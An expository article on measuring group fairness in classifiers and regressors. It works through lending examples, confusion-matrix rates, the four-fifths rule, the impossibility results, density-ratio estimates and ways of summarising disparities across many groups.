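# Measuring group fairness in classifiers and regressors: disparity measures and their relation to utility

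## Groups, predictions, thresholds and utility

Banks, employers and hospitals use predictive models to estimate things they do not yet know about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A model may be more accurate for one group than for another, or lead to favourable decisions more often for one group. A group disparity measure expresses this difference as a number. Interpreting that number requires some knowledge of how predictions become decisions and how good the predictions are.

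In credit scoring, for example, several steps lie between an applicant's records and a loan, and groups can differ at each step. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, with higher scores indicating lower risk, and lenders commonly require at least 620 for loans at the best rates. The study counted a person as in default if they failed to pay a debt on at least one account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months.

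The first is the data, because a lender knows whether its past borrowers repaid but usually not whether the people it turned away would have. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that the people a model learns from therefore differ from the people it later scores. The measured risk also depends on how the outcome is defined. In the 2003 data, a score of 620 corresponded to an 18% rate of default on any account, but only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan.

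Hardt and colleagues found that the 2003 scores predicted repayment more accurately for white borrowers than for the minority groups. They also note that inputs such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps could vary with culture, and therefore with race.

The lender then sets a threshold that puts applicants scoring 619 and 620 on opposite sides. A different threshold would approve different shares of each group from the same scores. Atif and Giudici therefore treat a disparity in decisions as a property of the model and its threshold together. The lender may have chosen that threshold based on risk appetite or market conditions. The final decision can be more than a yes or no. Scores can also influence the interest rate or trigger a manual review, so two approved applicants may still be treated differently.

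### Models and groups

Papers on group fairness use terms in conflicting ways. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the terminology "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. This section therefore defines a few terms first.

A *classifier* predicts a category, most often one of two, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A *regressor* predicts a quantity, such as the sum the borrower will pay back. Many classifiers contain something close to a regressor, because they first give each person a number, the *score*, which is often an estimated probability. A score above the *decision threshold* leads to a positive decision. Scores need not come from machine learning. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, which is a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Someone could use a threshold of 30 to flag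 people at risk of diabetes, but the index tends to be too high for tall people, so errors would fall unevenly on groups that differ in height.

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that has served as a basis for unjustified treatment and that the law often singles out. For US lending, the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Whether an unequal effect alone breaks this law is disputed. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, denies in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the statute allows claims against neutral policies merely for their unequal effects. Two organisations sued over the rule in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair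 Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side.

A *group* consists of the people who share a value of a protected attribute. An *intersectional group* shares a combination of values, for example black women; four categories of race and two of sex make eight such groups. Combining attributes is easy, but *Classification* warns that it does not by itself address the distinct disadvantages that members of several protected categories may face. Groups also shrink quickly as the number of categories grows. In the synthetic hiring data of *Group Fairness Metrics*, a teaching text, only 22 non-binary applicants have the highest test score, so one more positive prediction would raise their positive prediction rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

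The *base rate* is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. If 80 of a group's 100 applicants would repay, the group's base rate is 0.80. Base rates often differ between groups.

Leaving race or sex out of a lending model seldom prevents group disparities, because other inputs carry much of the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small statistical correlation with being female. One such clue is weak evidence of a visitor's gender, but the many clues in a browsing history can together predict it well. Atif and Giudici designed their method for models that do not receive the protected attribute, which is used only in the later audit. They tried four kinds of model on US mortgage data and, for all four, rejected the hypothesis of fairness, defined as prediction errors having the same distribution in every group.

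### One confusion matrix and its rates

A *confusion matrix* counts how often each combination of a classifier's decision and the actual outcome occurs. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from one group. Repayment is the positive outcome, and approval is the positive decision.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 64 true positives | 16 false negatives | 80 |
| Would default | 6 false positives | 14 true negatives | 20 |
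| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The usual rates are all fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved, out of all applicants | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| True positive rate (recall) | Approved, out of those who would repay | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | Refused, out of those who would repay | 16/80 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | Approved, out of those who would default | 6/20 = 0.30 |
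| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | Would repay, out of those approved | 64/70 = 0.91 |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions, out of all applicants | (64 + 14)/100 = 0.78 |

Some analysts code default as the positive outcome instead. False positives and false negatives then swap, which *Classification* describes as a frequent source of confusion.

An actual lender could not complete this matrix. It would know that it approved 70 people and that 64 of them repaid, which is enough to calculate the selection rate and the precision. The other four rates depend on how the 30 refused applicants would have behaved, which nobody observes. The 2003 credit data partly solve this problem by recording default on any account, with any lender.

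A *group value* is any of these rates computed within one group. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes measuring group fairness as computing one metric separately for each group and seeing how far the results differ. Most fairness criteria in the literature require one or another of these rates to be equal across groups.

Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups, and which group a classifier serves worse can depend on the rate used to compare them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) takes the most accurate classifier possible with the 2003 scores and applies it to white and black borrowers. The classifier's overall accuracy is 0.88, but its precision is 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for black borrowers, so approved black borrowers were more than twice as likely to default as approved white borrowers (21% against 9%). However, 20% of refused white borrowers would have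 repaid, against 13% of refused black borrowers.

A regressor has no confusion matrix, since its predictions are rarely exactly right or wrong. The standard measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, yᵢ the true value for person i and ŷᵢ the predicted one. Say a model predicts that three borrowers will pay back 2, 3 and 5 thousand dollars, and each pays back 3 thousand. The errors are 1, 0 and 2 thousand, their squares 1, 0 and 4, and the mean squared error is 5/3, or about 1.67. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total. As with the rates, an analyst can compute the mean squared error for each group.

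### Two senses of utility

Much of the machine learning literature uses *utility* to mean how well a model predicts, as measured by accuracy or mean squared error. Papers on fairness also use the word in its older economic sense, the benefit or harm that follows from a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, describes a decision maker that maximizes expected utility, meaning the payoff from its decisions, subject to a group fairness condition. Calling this second sense *decision utility* leaves *utility* for predictive performance.

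A more accurate policy can be less profitable. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times what a good loan earns. With the matrix above, this lender earns 64 units on its good loans and loses about 27 on the bad ones, for a profit of roughly 37. If it approved everybody, accuracy would rise from 0.78 to 0.80, because 80 of the 100 applicants would repay, but it would earn 80 units and lose about 91, for a net loss of roughly 11.

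How much the two differ depends on the assumed costs, which are partly guesswork. *Classification* analyses data from the same source with a cost ratio of 6 and calls that choice rather arbitrary. At that ratio, the lender's profit falls to 28 units, and approving everyone would lose 40 units.

These sums also include only utility to the lender. The 16 applicants who would have repaid but got no loan count only as lost profit, regardless of how the refusal affected them. A fuller account of decision utility would include the effects on applicants, which may well differ between groups.

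### Ordinary training and Pareto dominance

Most models come out of a procedure called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), or ordinary training. The developer collects examples with known outcomes and chooses a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each error. An algorithm then searches for the model with the lowest average penalty over the examples:

minimize (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for person i, outcome of person i)

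If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the ideal classifier approves everyone whose probability of repayment exceeds 0.5. With the lender's penalties of 82 and 18, the threshold rises to 0.82.

This formula does not distinguish between groups, so a group's weight in the average depends only on its size. The 2003 data as tabulated in *Classification* contain 133,165 white people and 7,906 Asian people with both a score and an outcome. If a developer trained a model on a sample with those proportions, a decrease of 0.006 in the average loss among white borrowers would offset an increase of 0.10 among Asian borrowers. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce a gap between groups, but it does not penalize one.

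Models can then be compared on both utility and disparity. One model *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.06 between two groups' true positive rates, while model B has an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.09. A dominates B, so there is no reason to prefer B on these two criteria. If B's gap were 0.02 instead, neither model would dominate, and choosing between them would require deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

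Whether a model is dominant depends on which models it is compared with. In the mortgage study by Atif and Giudici, models built from many decision trees did better than logistic regression, a traditional method of credit scoring, on accuracy and the study's fairness measure taken together. Yet all four kinds of model in the study failed the fairness test.

### What a group measure leaves out

A group fairness measure describes how one quantity, computed over whole groups, differs between them. Two applicants with nearly identical finances may get opposite decisions even when the group figures are equal. Detecting this requires a way to measure how similar two people are. *Individual fairness* takes this approach, but Hardt and colleagues observe that a suitable similarity measure can be hard to find. Group measures also do not reveal the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues construct two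 imaginary worlds with the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly; in the other, it uses only a feature such as wealth, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between groups. No test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores can tell these worlds apart. The recorded outcome may also be unreliable or biased, and equal error rates measured against a biased record are weak evidence of fairness. Finally, groups may differ in how much their members must change to get a favourable decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which uses mortgage data, argues that even when acceptance rates or error rates are equal, a group with larger loans relative to the value of its homes will typically need a larger cut in borrowing or a larger rise in income to win approval.

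## Which quantities are compared between groups

The simplest disparity measures compute the same group value for two groups and subtract one result from the other. In the lending example, the 100 applicants in the confusion matrix above are group A. Suppose the lender also scores 100 applicants from group B, 50 of whom would repay. It approves 35 of those 50 and 15 of the 50 who would default.

| Group value | Probability within the group | A | B | Gap (A − B) | Criterion if the gap is zero |
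|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(approved) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | P(approved, given would repay) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | P(approved, given would default) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Equalized odds, if the true positive rates are also equal |
| Precision | P(would repay, given approved) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.21 | Predictive parity |
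| Accuracy | P(decision correct) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | Overall accuracy equality |

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) write such gaps as signed differences with the generally advantaged group first, so the sign shows which group has the higher rate. Other analysts use only the absolute value.

### Gaps for classifiers

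The gap in selection rates is the easiest measure to compute because it doesn't require data on outcomes. It suits settings such as hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for similar selection rates across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the measure hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend and left it out of her analysis.

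Ignoring outcomes also has drawbacks. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each group. A perfect classifier, however, violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. If the lender in the example approved exactly the people who would repay, the selection rates would be 0.80 and 0.50. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation of the fairness software library Fairlearn, therefore ties demographic parity to one of two assumptions, either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately record something unjust.

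A gap in selection rates can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the decisions. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. But women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and within departments the gap mostly disappeared. According to Fairlearn, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men.

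*Equal opportunity* compares true positive rates. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in each group. This is a natural choice when the main harm is a wrongful refusal. The measure doesn't cover people who would default, so a lender could approve many of them in one group and few in the other without affecting it.

*Equalized odds* covers both kinds of error. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence between the prediction and the group among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means two equations:

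P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

A perfect classifier always has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, which was one reason for proposing equalized odds. A lender that approves everybody also satisfies this criterion, since both rates are then 1 in each group. A classifier can therefore have a zero gap without making any real prediction.

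Equalized odds produces two gaps, which must be combined to get a single number. Fairlearn takes the larger one, while others take the average. In the lending example, the larger gap is 0.10 and the average is 0.05. The two methods differ more on a toy dataset in Fairlearn's documentation, which has 18 people in three groups. The true positive rates differ by at most 0.2, but the false positive rates differ by 1.0, the largest possible difference, so Fairlearn returns 1.0, whereas the average would be 0.6. That 1.0 depends on only three people with negative outcomes, two in one group and one in another. Averaging can also hide a disparity if the gaps keep their signs. A true positive gap of +0.10 and a false positive gap of −0.10 average to zero, although one group does worse on both rates.

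A gap in *precision* means that the same decision predicts the outcome less reliably in one group than in another. In the example, 9% of approved applicants in group A would default, against 30% in group B. A lender that relies on its approvals would care about this, as would a judge who relies on a risk label. Kallus and colleagues call such a gap a "disparate benefit of the doubt". They also define the matching gap for refusals, which compares the share of refused applicants in each group who would have defaulted. In the example, this share is 14 of 30 in group A and 35 of 50 in group B, so more than half of the refusals in group A were wrong.

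Precision was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk labels were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. At cutoffs of 4 or more on the ten-point scale, COMPAS satisfied predictive parity but had unequal error rates.

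*Overall accuracy equality* compares the share of correct decisions in each group. It can be useful where both kinds of error are about equally bad, as in some recognition tasks. But it adds the two kinds together, so a group whose only errors are ten wrongful refusals per 100 applicants has the same accuracy as a group whose only errors are ten bad loans per 100.

To measure any of these gaps, the analyst must know each person's group, which often isn't recorded. Kallus and colleagues note that US lenders could not collect race and ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Analysts therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and the US consumer finance regulator used such estimates in a case that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Kallus and colleagues prove that when one dataset holds the decisions and another holds the group labels, the two together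 generally determine only a range of possible gaps. That range can be wide if surname and address are weak predictors of race.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

An analyst can also divide the lower rate by the higher one instead of subtracting. Equal rates then give 1, and smaller numbers mean more disparity. The lending example has a difference in selection rates of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

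The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can rank models differently. Selection rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by 0.05, and members of one group are twice as likely to be selected, so the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger is 0.5. Rates of 0.95 and 0.90 also differ by 0.05, but their ratio is about 0.95. The difference shows how many more people per hundred get the decision, which is often what matters for the total harm. The ratio is more sensitive when the decision is rare. It also depends on which decision the analyst counts. If selection rates are 0.95 and 0.90, the refusal rates are 0.05 and 0.10, and their ratio is 0.5, while the size of the difference is still 0.05.

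The best-known ratio is the *four-fifths rule* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. As set out in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection procedure as having an adverse impact on a group if

selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group < 0.8

A hiring process with the selection rates of the lending example would fall below this line. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 may count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged members of the group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual, or if the ratio is based on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, an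 employer that hires three of ten women and five of ten men has a ratio of 0.6, but hiring two more of the women would make the rates equal.

Papers on machine learning often use 0.8 as a general test of fairness, which Fairlearn calls a misapplication. The rule provides initial evidence in a specific area of US law, where a court would still examine the particulars of the case. Nothing about the number makes it suitable for loans or medical care. The rule may also be losing its legal role. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring had gone to the White House for review. That description fits the guidelines containing the rule.

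### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

It would be convenient to require every gap to be zero, but when base rates differ this is impossible for any realistic classifier. The reason is arithmetic, and Chouldechova gives it in one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its precision, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of n people:

1. There are p × n people with a positive outcome, and the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them. The number of true positives is therefore TP = p × n × (1 − FNR).
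2. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Solving for FP gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p) × n people with a negative outcome.

Putting these together, n cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right, so their false positive rates must also differ.

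Group B has a base rate of 0.5, a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 0.30. In another group, C, only 30 of 100 applicants would repay, but precision and the false negative rate are the same as in group B. The lender approves 21 of the 30 who would repay. For 70% of approvals to go to people who would repay, it must also approve 9 of the 70 who would default. The false positive rate in group C is therefore 9/70, or 0.13.

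The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 0.13 to match the other group's, but with precision still at 0.7, the equation would require a false negative rate of 0.7 in group B. The lender would then refuse 35 of the 50 people in group B who would repay, compared with 9 of 30 in the other group.

Requiring equalized odds instead moves the gap elsewhere. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The precision in group C then drops to 0.5, because fewer of its applicants would repay in the first place. The selection rates differ too, since

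selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate. This gives 0.50 in group B and 0.42 in group C. Under equalized odds, the selection rates match only if the base rates do, or if the classifier approves people who would repay and people who would default equally often, in which case its decisions are useless as predictions.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual false negative rate was also lower for black defendants, which raises the ratio further. Chouldechova also considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high-risk a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Under this policy, non-reoffenders in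 the group with the higher false positive rate receive a longer average penalty than those in the other group, by the difference between the two penalties times the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties were two years apart and the false positive rates were 0.30 and 0.13, the average difference would be about four months.

The equation allows one exception, when precision is 1 in both groups, meaning that nobody who gets approved defaults. Both false positive rates are then zero whatever the base rates are, and the false negative rates can also be equal. Few classifiers come close to this. Forced gaps can also be small. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.48, the same precision and false negative rate as before would give false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.28.

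Could scores avoid the problem by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that they mostly cannot. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in a group who get a score of, say, 0.6, 60% have a positive outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
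- *Balance for the negative class*: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equalized odds to average scores. The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y that of people with a positive outcome. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so for each group

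(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but does not distinguish between individuals.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that satisfying all three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The results hold for any method of producing scores, including human judgement. They do not determine which condition to give up. Dropping calibration, for example, makes both balance conditions achievable. An analyst who reports only one gap makes this choice implicitly, and the reader still needs to know the other gaps.

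### Errors and predictions of regressors

For regressors, the simplest measure is the difference in mean prediction, mean(ŷ) in group A minus mean(ŷ) in group B. It resembles the gap in selection rates, and its main weakness is also that it ignores outcomes. It can also miss differences that the average hides. If a model predicts $3,000 for everyone in one group, and $1,000 for half of the other group and $5,000 for the rest, the means are equal. But a lender that required a prediction of at least $4,000 would approve nobody from the first group and half of the second. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) therefore defines demographic parity for regressors more strictly, requiring the share of predictions at or above z to be the same in every group for every value of z. Checking this requires comparing whole distributions.

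The difference in mean signed error brings outcomes in. The signed error is ŷ − y, so a positive average means that the model overestimates the group. This is the relevant figure if, say, a model systematically underestimates one group's income or medical needs. It is linked to the difference in mean prediction by a simple identity:

gap in mean prediction = gap in mean outcome + gap in mean signed error

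If one group repays $4,000 on average and another repays $3,000, a model with the same mean prediction for both groups must have a $1,000 gap in mean signed error. As with classifiers, the gaps in mean prediction and mean signed error cannot both be zero when the groups' average outcomes differ.

A signed error can average to zero in a group that the model predicts badly. Suppose a model overestimates half of group A by 2 thousand dollars and underestimates the other half by the same amount, while it overestimates everyone in group B by 0.5 thousand. The mean signed errors are 0 and 0.5, which makes group B look worse off. The mean squared errors are 4 and 0.25, with the opposite ranking. The reason is that

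mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the errors

and the signed measure leaves out the variance.

The gap in mean squared error between groups does not show the direction of the errors. A group whose incomes the model always overestimates by 1,000 has the same mean squared error as one whose incomes it always underestimates by 1,000, even though these mistakes could have opposite consequences. The gap may also reflect differences in how variable the outcomes are. If incomes vary more in one group for reasons that the inputs do not capture, even the best possible model will have larger errors for that group.

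This last point makes equality of errors a questionable goal, since a developer may be able to reach it only by making predictions worse for the easier group. Agarwal and colleagues propose *bounded group loss* instead. They choose an acceptable level ζ (the Greek letter zeta) and require that

average loss in group g ≤ ζ, for every group g

Bounded group loss requires every group's loss to be at most ζ, which limits the loss of the worst-off group. The loss can be the squared error or another penalty. Suppose one model has mean squared errors of 1 and 4 in two groups, and another has 4 in both. The gap is 3 for the first model and 0 for the second, although neither group has a lower error under the second. Both models satisfy the bound if ζ is 4 and violate it if ζ is 3. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest using bounded group loss as a diagnostic, because a group whose loss cannot be brought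 down to ζ probably needs more data or more informative inputs.

However, the measure does not distinguish between errors below the bound. With ζ at 4, a model with errors of 0.1 and 3.9 passes, and so does one with errors of 2 and 2. The result also depends on the choice of ζ, which someone has to justify for each application.

### Density-ratio estimates

The averages above each capture one aspect of how predictions relate to groups. Some researchers instead try to measure the whole dependence in one number, using a *density ratio*. For each possible prediction ŷ, this compares how common the prediction is in two groups:

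r(ŷ) = P(ŷ | A) / P(ŷ | B)

If predictions are independent of group, the ratio is 1 for every prediction. If a prediction is three times as common in group A, its ratio is 3. A similar ratio, computed among people with the same true outcome, measures departures from equalized odds.

Predictions on a continuous scale rarely repeat exactly, so an analyst cannot simply count them. A common workaround uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as

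r(ŷ) = P(A | ŷ) / P(B | ŷ) × P(B) / P(A)

The analyst trains a classifier to predict a person's group from the regressor's prediction ŷ, inserts the classifier's probabilities into this formula, and averages the ratios over all data points to get the disparity figure. The figure therefore depends on the classifier as well as the regressor being examined.

Early signs suggested that the density-ratio measure is unreliable. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) trained 22 regressors on each of three datasets and ranked them by four measures of demographic parity. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The density-ratio ranking had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with the other three on data about law students' grades,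 but only 0.22 to 0.44 on data about insurance costs. Two of the other measures, one that sorts predictions into many classes and one that compares cumulative distributions, had a correlation of at least 0.90 with each other on every dataset.

The same researchers then varied the classifier inside the density-ratio method. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) used 22 regressors on the same three tasks, which involve about 20,000 law students, 2,000 communities with crime rates and 1,300 insurance customers. They tried logistic regression, two close variants of it (ridge and lasso), and two *kernel* versions that can fit curved boundaries. The three simple classifiers ranked the regressors similarly, with correlations of at least 0.87. When measuring dependence between predictions and groups, the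 correlations between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel version were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets, and those between the two kernel versions were 0.10, −0.58 and −0.67. On the last two datasets, switching from one kernel to the other tended to reverse which regressors looked fairer.

Part of the problem is division by small numbers. For groups of equal size, a classifier that is 99.90% sure of a person's group produces a ratio of 999, and one that is 99.99% sure produces a ratio of 9,999. A few such people can dominate the average. For one regressor on the crime data, logistic regression gave 112 data points a probability above 0.999, and the resulting disparity figure was 79.78. Almajed and colleagues then capped the probabilities:

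| Highest probability allowed | Disparity figure |
|---|---|
| No cap | 79.78 |
| 0.999 | 46.17 |
| 0.99 | 8.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 |

With the strictest cap, the figure is close to 1, the value it would have under independence. The regressor's predictions were the same in all four rows.

To compare the estimates with true values, Almajed and colleagues simulated 40 datasets from two normal distributions, moving the groups gradually apart. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true values when the groups overlapped heavily, but only 0.66 when they were far apart. With the groups far apart, the correlation was 0.96 for logistic regression and −0.21 for the polynomial kernel, so the choice of classifier mattered most where the disparity was largest. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 restored most of the agreement in the simulations, but on the real datasets it sometimes improved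 agreement, sometimes changed nothing and sometimes made it worse. A density-ratio figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classifier and cap, if any, were used, and the 2024 study's advice to report several measures is especially relevant to it.

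## Combining the figures for several groups into one number

Comparing two groups takes one subtraction, but four groups make six pairs and 40 groups make 780, so anyone comparing models across many groups has to condense the figures. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) imagine a practitioner who must choose among three text classifiers from bar charts of their accuracy for 15 age groups and 40 languages. A real choice may involve hundreds of models. They call the quantity computed within each group, such as precision or accuracy, the *base metric*, and the number that summarizes the group values the *meta-metric*. The meta-metric is chosen separately, and the choice can affect which of two models looks fairer.

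### Eight summaries of the same accuracies

Take two models that serve the same four groups with these accuracies:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In the formulas below, K is the number of groups, uₖ is the value for group k, ū is the simple average of the group values, and abs means the absolute value.

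| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity | max uₖ − min uₖ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Max-min ratio | max uₖ / min uₖ | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Largest deviation from the average | max abs(uₖ − ū) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Mean disparity | (1/K) × Σ abs(uₖ − ū) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Total disparity | Σ abs(uₖ − ū) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Between-group variance | (1/K) × Σ (uₖ − ū)² | 0.0035 | 0.0064 |
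| Generalized entropy (α = 2) | (1/2K) × Σ [(uₖ/ū)² − 1] | 0.0024 | 0.0045 |
| Worst-group utility | min uₖ | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The maximum disparity, the ratio and the worst-group utility depend only on the best and worst groups, so they are the same for both models. Model A does better on mean disparity, total disparity, variance and entropy, because it has one group at 0.76 where model B has two. Model B does better on the largest deviation, because group 4 is alone at the bottom in model A and the average is therefore further from it.

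Total disparity and worst-group utility come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, and the other six from Lum and colleagues, who divide the variance by K − 1 instead of K. That would give 0.0047 and 0.0085. Generalized entropy is a family of inequality indices with a parameter α, and its general form is

1/(Kα(α − 1)) × Σ [(uₖ/ū)^α − 1]

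With α = 2, it equals the between-group variance divided by 2ū².

Wang and colleagues evaluate VFair, their method for training models without group labels, with worst-group utility (WU), maximum utility disparity (MUD), total utility disparity (TUD) and a variance (VAR). Their formula for TUD sums uₖ − ū without absolute value signs. If ū is the simple average of the groups, the positive and negative differences cancel and the sum is always zero. The reported values are positive and fit only the version with absolute values. On AgeDB, a collection of photographs split by gender, TUD equals MUD for all four methods tested, which is always the case for two groups when the distances are absolute. AgeDB's groups have a ratio of about 4 to 6, so even if ū were the average over all people, a signed sum would be only about a fifth of the gap between the groups. VAR is the variance of individual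 prediction errors, not of the group values.

### How far the summaries can disagree

Let R be the maximum disparity among K groups. The best group is above the average and the worst group is below it, so their distances from the average add up to R. The other groups' distances can only increase this sum, so total disparity is at least R. It equals R when all the other groups are at the average.

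Total disparity is largest when every group sits at one end of the range, since it is a convex function of each group value. If m groups are at the top and K − m at the bottom, the average lies mR/K above the bottom. Each top group is then (K − m)R/K away from the average and each bottom group mR/K away, so

total disparity = 2m(K − m)R/K

This expression peaks at m = K/2, where it equals KR/2. For an even number of groups, therefore,

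R ≤ total disparity ≤ KR/2

The same arrangements give the limits for the variance. With two groups at a distance of R/2 from the average and the rest exactly on it, the variance is 2(R/2)²/K. With half the groups at each end, every group is R/2 away. This gives

R²/(2K) ≤ between-group variance ≤ R²/4

For the four groups in the example, the maximum disparity R is 0.16, so the total disparity must be between 0.16 and 0.32, and the variance must be between 0.0032 and 0.0064. Model B reaches both upper limits, and model A is close to the lower ones. With 40 groups, each upper limit is 20 times the lower one, so the maximum disparity alone is a poor guide to the total.

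With two groups, the limits coincide. Total disparity equals R, mean disparity is R/2 and the variance is R²/4, so all of them rank models in the same order. With three groups, total disparity is always twice the largest deviation, so these two measures still rank models in the same order. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*, compare eight such measures from research on planning problems, such as where to build facilities, and prove that only two pairs are equivalent when there are more than three groups. One pair is the range and the largest pairwise difference, which both equal the maximum disparity.

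The largest deviation from the average is easy to confuse with the maximum disparity, because people describe both as the worst gap. The largest deviation lies between R/2 and (K − 1)R/K, so it can be as little as half the maximum disparity. If an organisation sets a tolerance of 0.10, both models in the example pass on the largest deviation but fail on the maximum disparity.

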